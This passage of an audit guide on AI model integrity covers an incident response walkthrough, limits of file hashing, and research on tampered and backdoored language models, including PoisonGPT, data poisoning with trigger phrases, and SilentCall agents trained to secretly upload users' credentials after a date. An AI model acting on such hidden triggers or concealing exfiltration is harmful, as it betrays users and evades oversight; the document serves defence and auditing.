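The second engineer acknowledged the toy model's alert at 2:24 a.m. on Monday, 30 November. Server A was still running the approved files, but server B had loaded the model at 4 a.m. on Sunday, after the account deploy-2 changed config.json. The night might continue like this:

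| Time | Action | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 02:31 | The engineer hashes the file from a second machine and again gets 6b86b273 | The mismatch is real |
| 02:40 | A search of the change records finds no such hash | Treat it as a suspected incident |
| 02:46 | The engineer blocks new loads and phones the incident lead | Server A may continue |
| 02:55 | The lead cuts server B's network connections but leaves it switched on | Server A can handle the night's traffic alone |
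| 03:20 | The engineer copies the altered file, the storage log and server B's memory to write-once storage | The copied file's hash is right, so restoration can begin when ready |
| 03:50 | The storage log shows that deploy-2 also added a script, helper.py, at 03:11 on Sunday | Treat server B as compromised |
| 04:10 | The lead revokes deploy-2's key and replaces every password and key that server B held | The known route is closed |
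| 05:30 | The engineer copies the approved set from a backup into a new folder; all three hashes match and there are no extra files | Servers may load from the new folder |
| 06:10 | A newly built server C verifies and loads the model | Return to full service |
| 09:30 | The team finds deploy-2's key in a script that a former contractor could still read | Ask lawyers about contacting the police |
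| 14:00 | Reviewers finish with server B's outputs and network records | Tell customers the same day |

The monitoring job missed helper.py because it checked only the files in the manifest. The change to config.json allowed the script to run when server B loaded the model. The weights on disk were intact, but the script ran inside the loading process, where it could have changed the copy in memory or read customers' messages. Server B had served customers for almost 23 hours. The reviewers compared a sample of its answers with those of the approved model and found no difference. But network records showed that the server had sent 3 MB to an unknown address. Nobody could rule out that this included messages, so the company told its customers.

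The company doesn't have to report the incident under the two state laws because it didn't train a frontier model, nobody was injured, and the altered file contained no weights. Its lawyers still have to consider the privacy rules, since the messages may have contained personal data.

If the engineer had only changed the 1 back to 0 at 2:31 and rerun the check, all three files would have passed. But the script would have stayed active on server B, deploy-2's key would still have worked, and the ticket would have recorded a successful repair.

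### Auditing the ticket

SEF-09's audit steps include verifying that the organisation has defined which events require an incident record. The auditor applies that rule to the year's alerts, lists the tickets that should exist, and then examines each one:

| Part of the ticket | Evidence to compare it with | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Times | Logs from the monitoring job, paging service and servers | Someone entered all the times the next day |
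| Decisions | The response plan, and the names of those allowed to decide | The person who closed the ticket had written to the file |
| Preserved file | A fresh hash of the copy, which should match the alert | The ticket only describes the file |
| Order of steps | The storage log, which should show the copy before the restoration | The restoration came first |
| Restoration | A later check against the original baseline | Someone changed the baseline instead |
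| Cause | Log entries or a disk test that support it | "Probably a disk fault", with no test |

For the toy model, the auditor can calculate that it took 46 minutes from the failed check to block new loads, 55 minutes to isolate server B, and four hours and ten minutes to return to full service. The file had been altered for 22 hours and 48 minutes before the check, a delay due to the detection schedule and not the response team. The auditor should also ask why server B could load an altered file, since a check at load would have stopped it on Sunday morning.

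Staff may close a ticket as "cause unknown" if they record what they examined and why the evidence was insufficient. That record is more useful than a confident guess, and the organisation can see from it which logs it lacks. If a third of the year's tickets end this way, the auditor should report the missing logs as a finding.

The follow-up matters as much as the response on the night. The Coalition for Secure AI advises holding a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident and assigning an owner to each improvement. Nelson and colleagues recommend sharing lessons as soon as someone identifies them. In this case the company should extend the job to report unlisted files, add the check at load and remove keys from shared scripts. A seeded test can confirm that the extended job works. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors of cloud providers to examine a sample of corrective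 actions from audits and confirm that the provider followed them up. The company can check its incident tickets the same way.

Reading the tickets together can reveal a pattern that no single ticket shows. For example, three mismatches in a year may each have been closed as a disk fault, but they look suspicious together if the files were on different disks and the same account had last written to all three.

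### When there has been no real failure

If an organisation has no tickets to examine, auditors can look at records of its response plan exercises, which SEF-04 requires at planned intervals or after significant changes. For model providers, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors confirm that these records include the objectives, what happened, the gaps and the follow-up. It also has them review how the plan improved, especially for scenarios that involve model integrity. A company that has rehearsed only ransomware and phishing has little evidence that it could handle an altered model.

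The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a scenario, and separate technical drills that test containment and recovery and measure response times. A discussion is an easy way to find out that two managers each think the other can take a model offline, but it can't show that the backup is readable or that the engineer on duty has permission to block new loads.

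A seeded test can supply that evidence if the organisation continues it after the alert is acknowledged. The engineer on duty preserves the altered dummy file, restores the approved one from backup and verifies it, while the auditor records the times. The storage log will show whether the engineer copied the altered file before restoring the approved one. Since no server may load the dummy model, the organisation has to rehearse the fallback separately by switching a test service to the last verified version.

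The auditor should look for records of exercises that went badly. If every record for three years shows complete success, the scenarios were probably too easy, or someone made the results look better than they were. A better record might show that the incident lead was on holiday, the deputy couldn't open the backup account, and the restoration took five hours instead of one. The auditor then checks that the deputy now has access and that a later exercise tested it.

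SEF-07 also requires organisations to test their response procedures at least annually. Its audit step for model providers is looser because it allows tests "at least annually or bi-annually", and "bi-annually" can mean twice a year or every two years. The control takes precedence, so a company that last tested its procedures eighteen months ago has not met the requirement.

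## What a passed check does and does not show

After the engineer restored the toy model, all three files matched the baseline. A manager who reads that result will probably conclude that the company is now running the sound model it approved. This conclusion needs four premises:

1. The stored files are identical to those in the baseline.
2. The baseline describes the model that the company approved.
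3. The approved model was sound.
4. The servers run the stored files, and run them as intended.

A hash comparison supports only the first premise, and only if the machine that did the hashing is trustworthy. The other premises can be false even when every check passes.

### A compromised hashing machine

An intruder who controls the machine that runs the checks can make it record "match" without reading any files. *Modelstamp* excludes this case from its guarantees, which apply only if nobody has tampered with the verification program or the computer it runs on.

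Asking the machine for the hash itself helps little, because the machine can copy the expected value from the baseline. A better test, for an auditor with a trusted copy of the model, is to choose a fresh random number, put it in front of the file, and ask for the hash of the two together. The machine can compute that value only from the original bytes. But an intruder who kept the original in a hidden folder could still return the right hash while the servers loaded an altered file. A seeded test with a dummy file may not expose the intruder either, because a checking program rigged to pass one particular model will still report a change to the dummy file.

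A second verifier is a stronger safeguard. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) is about detecting the theft of weights through a model's outputs, but two of its suggestions also suit file hashing. One is to use several verification servers, run by different teams in isolated environments. The other is to keep the verification code simple so that people can watch changes to it closely.

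The benefit of a second verifier depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose an intruder has a 2% chance of controlling each verifier. If the two are fully independent, the chance of controlling both is 0.02², or 0.04%. If there is also a 1% chance that the intruder obtains an administrator account with access to both, the chance of controlling both rises to about 1.04%, almost all of it from the shared account. The auditor should therefore compare who administers the two machines, how people log in to them and where their software updates come from.

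### A swap before the baseline

If someone swaps a model before the company records its baseline, every later check will pass the wrong files. The swap can happen even before the model reaches the company, if an engineer downloads it from a look-alike page.

AI-Radar's *A Sophisticated Attack Undermines Trust in Public LLM Registries* describes a Hugging Face repository that posed as an OpenAI release and spread data-stealing malware to Windows machines. The repository recorded about 244,000 downloads before its removal, though HiddenLayer, the security firm that investigated it, suspects the attackers inflated the number.

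A signed build record narrows this gap by stating who produced a file, with which program and from which inputs. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends signing checkpoints, verifying them before each further stage of training, and keeping a manifest of the training data with exact versions and checksums. The auditor can then compare hashes from stage to stage. If the file that fine-tuning produced and the file that the next step, conversion, started from have different hashes, somebody may have swapped the file in between.

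An auditor can seldom repeat a training run as they can a conversion. Huynh and Hardouin point out in *PoisonGPT*, their 2023 demonstration with a tampered model, that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights, and that retraining would often cost too much anyway. The training record is therefore a signed claim by whoever ran the training system. An intruder who controlled that system could obtain a validly signed record for a tampered model.

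### Hashing an unsound model

For their demonstration, Huynh and Hardouin edited one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the group EleutherAI, so that it gave Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the h. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%.

That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a benchmark about toxic language doesn't test whether a model knows who landed on the moon. The practical harm was probably small. In a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Huynh called it unlikely that anyone had used the model in production. A comparison with EleutherAI's own file would have revealed the edit immediately. But if a company had taken its baseline from the edited copy, every check would have passed, because hashing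 only detects changes made after the baseline was taken.

When an attacker adds the hidden behaviour during training, there may be no clean original to compare with. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to measure how much poisoned data this takes. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, though 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

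The result depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Someone who can place a few hundred documents on the public web may therefore be able to influence a large model, although the largest model tested was about 200 times smaller than Kimi K3. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

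In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a more damaging behaviour by training agents, models that can run commands on a user's computer, to work normally until the date in their instructions reached 2026. From then on, the agents also uploaded the user's credentials. The backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in the main tests no reply mentioned the upload. On 18 benchmarks, the average scores of the larger poisoned models stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the original model's. Because its files would not change, such an agent could pass an integrity check on both 31 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, despite beginning to steal credentials in between.

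### Scanning for malware and backdoors

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code hidden in model files from bad behaviour learned in the weights. Malware scanning is the first defence against malicious code, and an organisation should scan the files before anything loads them. Scanning will not find a backdoor like the one in *SilentCall*, because that backdoor consists of ordinary numbers.

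Microsoft built a scanner for backdoors in model weights that gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then tests them as possible triggers. It needs access to the model files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The clean sample was small, so a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

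A clean scan is still useful evidence. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor of this kind, a clean result would lower the chance that a given model has one to about one in 8,200. It is much weaker evidence against a backdoor whose output varies, or against one in a model far larger than the biggest one tested, which had 14 billion parameters.

Other methods give clues that an investigator has to follow up. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats an insult when a prompt begins with a particular marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the insult. An investigator would know roughly where to look, but would still have to find the trigger.

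An organisation can also watch what an agent does. Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor inspects each command before it runs, so it needs no access to the weights. It caught every malicious command in their test, but these were all the same upload, so the result does not show how the monitor would handle a different attack. It also raised false alarms on 1.73% of legitimate commands, or about 17 a day for an agent that runs 1,000.

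Ordinary testing before approval could have exposed this backdoor if the testers had varied the date and recorded the agent's commands as well as its replies, but they would have had to guess that the date mattered.

### Memory faults in a loaded model

Once a server has loaded a model, changes to the copy in memory do not alter the stored files. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that one program can cause such a change in another program's model. The attack, on an NVIDIA A6000 workstation GPU, used Rowhammer, an effect in which very frequent access to some memory cells disturbs their neighbours. The attacking program shared the GPU with the model, and error correction was off.

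The damage depends on which bit flips. The models stored each weight in 16 bits: a sign *s*, an exponent *e* of five bits and a fraction *m* of ten bits. For ordinary values the weight is

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 adds 16 to *e*, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Changing the lowest bit of the fraction alters the weight by less than 0.1%.

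Lin and colleagues tried four such flips on five image-recognition models, with 50 attempts for each combination, and reported the worst result. The two flips in the top exponent bit cut every model's accuracy to 0.12% or less, from an average of 71%, while the two in the fraction had almost no effect.

Users would soon notice a model that is nearly always wrong. Subtler changes are more worrying. *GPUBreach* (2026) mentions earlier work that used flipped bits to jailbreak language models, or make them ignore their safety training. Restarting the server would reload the intact file and remove the fault.

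Error correction stops the 2025 attack. It slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3–10%, a modest slowdown on a shared GPU. But *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports far more errors on four related workstation GPUs, between 72,000 and 377,000 flipped bits per gigabyte with error correction off. Error correction repairs one flipped bit in each 16 bytes and detects two, but three can go undetected or lead to a wrong repair. The researchers found 387 double flips and two triple flips. With error correction on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until it was reset.

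The risk is much lower on the hardware that runs most large models. The 2026 attack caused no flips on the tested GPUs with HBM, the type of memory in data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100. Both attacks also work only if the attacker can run programs on the GPU. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) warns that error correction is off by default on many GPUs with the vulnerable type of memory. The auditor should record the type of GPU, whether error correction is on, and who else can run programs there.

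Administrators can watch the GPU's count of corrected errors for a sudden rise, but the 2026 researchers found that the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Periodically hashing the weights in GPU memory would reveal a lasting change to them. It wouldn't cover the model's working memory, such as the stored intermediate results of a conversation, because there is no approved value to compare it with.

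### The same files in different software

A software update can change a model's answers without altering its files. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the 16-bit format above, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 still leaves 2,048. Adding the two 1s first gives 2,050. If a new version of a library adds numbers in a different order, the model can produce slightly different probabilities, and sometimes a different word.

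*Modelstamp*'s comparison of software versions can reveal such an update. In 14 controlled tests, the tool reported the relevant changes, such as an update of the scikit-learn library from 1.5.1 to 1.5.2, and ignored changes to six unrelated packages. A version change doesn't prove that the model behaves differently, and its behaviour could also change while the versions match, because the tool doesn't record GPU drivers. The tool tracks nine packages but not PyTorch, which many language models run on, so an organisation that runs language models needs its own list of packages to track.

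Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model initially and 16% in the worst hour. The second, a server misconfiguration, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, which came from the compiler that translates code into machine instructions, sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. None of them changed the stored weights, so hashing the weights would not have revealed them.

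Tests on fixed inputs are a better way to find such faults. The organisation saves the approved model's answers to a set of questions, then repeats the questions after each software change and at regular intervals. The rounding differences would cause false alarms if the answers had to be identical, so it is better to compare scores or probabilities within a set tolerance.

If a fault affects 0.8% of conversations at random, 100 test conversations have a 55% chance of including at least one that is affected, and 500 have a 98% chance. The tests should be separate conversations on the live service, because Anthropic's system tended to keep sending follow-up questions to the same wrong server. An affected answer may also look normal. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company now plans to run quality tests continuously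 on its production systems.

### Attesting the model a server loads

Hardware attestation can connect the stored files to the running server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware produces a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, which a remote party can trace to the manufacturer. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) extends this to the model files. Its system starts up as follows:

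1. The developers put the expected hashes of the model files into the software image, so the hardware's measurement covers them.
2. At start-up, the software confirms that the GPU is in its protected mode and passes its own attestation.
3. A loading program hashes the downloaded weights, tokenizer and configuration, and compares them with the expected values.
4. The server loads the model only if they match.

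An outside verifier who knows the measurement of the approved image can then confirm that the server is running it. The verifier also has to read the code, or trust someone who has, because a matching measurement does not show that the loading program is free of faults. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a variant for secret weights, in which an open-source server hashes the weights it loads and includes the hash in the signed evidence. A customer can then check which model is running without receiving a copy.

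Companies already sell services based on this technology. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure cloud offers one whose publicly verifiable policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. The technology may not be available on other hardware for some time. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* describes hardware attestation as a future capability that depends on a new Intel technology.

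The evidence may also be older than it appears. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses that hash for every later answer, so the attestation stays the same even if a bit flips an hour later. NVIDIA's protected mode reduces the risk of such a flip by giving the whole GPU to one customer, which rules out the sharing that the 2025 memory attack needed.

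### Does file hashing give false comfort?

A critic could say that auditors like hashing because it is easy to test, and that a page of green ticks leads managers to think a model is safe when nobody has looked for a backdoor. Suppose, for illustration, that a company is 99.9% sure that its stored files match the baseline. Assuming each earlier step holds, it is 95% sure that the baseline describes what it approved, 90% sure that the approved model was sound, and 97% sure that the servers run it properly. Multiplying these gives 82.9% confidence overall. Perfect certainty about the stored files would add less than a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the company could gain from better testing before approval.

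Without the hash comparison, other evidence about a model loses much of its value. A safety test run in March is evidence about the model in service in December only if the model is the same, and comparing hashes is an easy way to establish that the files are identical. If a researcher later discovers a backdoor in a published model, the company can search its records for that model's hash and find every exact copy within minutes.

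If a file's hash matches at one check but not at the next, the file changed between the two checks. A failing behavioural test dates the change less precisely, because the fault may have existed for months before a test question exposed it.

The critic is right about how people read the results, which is a reason to report them more carefully. The weekly check is still worth running because it takes so little effort. An organisation that already hashes its models weekly and checks them at load should usually spend its next hour on build records or behavioural tests instead of more hashing.

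### Wording an auditor can defend

Even specialists can easily overstate what a passed check shows. A RAND table of security controls lists "maintaining the intended behavior of the model" as one benefit of hashes and signatures. These checks can help with that, but an auditor who repeated the claim in an opinion would be vouching for untested behaviour.

An audit opinion normally gives reasonable assurance, which means a high level of confidence but not certainty. It should name the criteria, the period and the models it covers, and state any exception next to the conclusion. For the company with 263 model directories, the auditor might write:

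In the auditor's opinion, the company ran weekly integrity checks, in all material respects, on 228 of its 263 stored model directories throughout the year to 30 November 2026. The other 35 had no monitoring, contrary to company policy. This opinion covers changes to stored files, but not whether the models were sound when the company approved them or how they behave in service.

Each statement in the detailed report needs the same care. The statements on the left assume that the auditor did the work they describe:

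| Subject | Defensible | Overclaims |
|---|---|---|
| Stored files | On 30 November 2026, every file in the 20 sampled model file sets matched its baseline | The company's models are unaltered |
| The past year | The job recorded a result for every scheduled check of the 228 monitored models | Nobody changed a model during the year |
| Detection | The job detected the changes that the auditor made in ten randomly chosen folders | The job would detect any tampering |
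| Approval | Each sampled baseline matched the hash in a dated approval | The models are the genuine originals |
| Soundness | A backdoor scan of the 20 sampled models, by a named method, found nothing | The models contain no backdoors |
| Models in service | The attested servers loaded files that matched the baseline at start-up | Customers always receive the approved model's answers |
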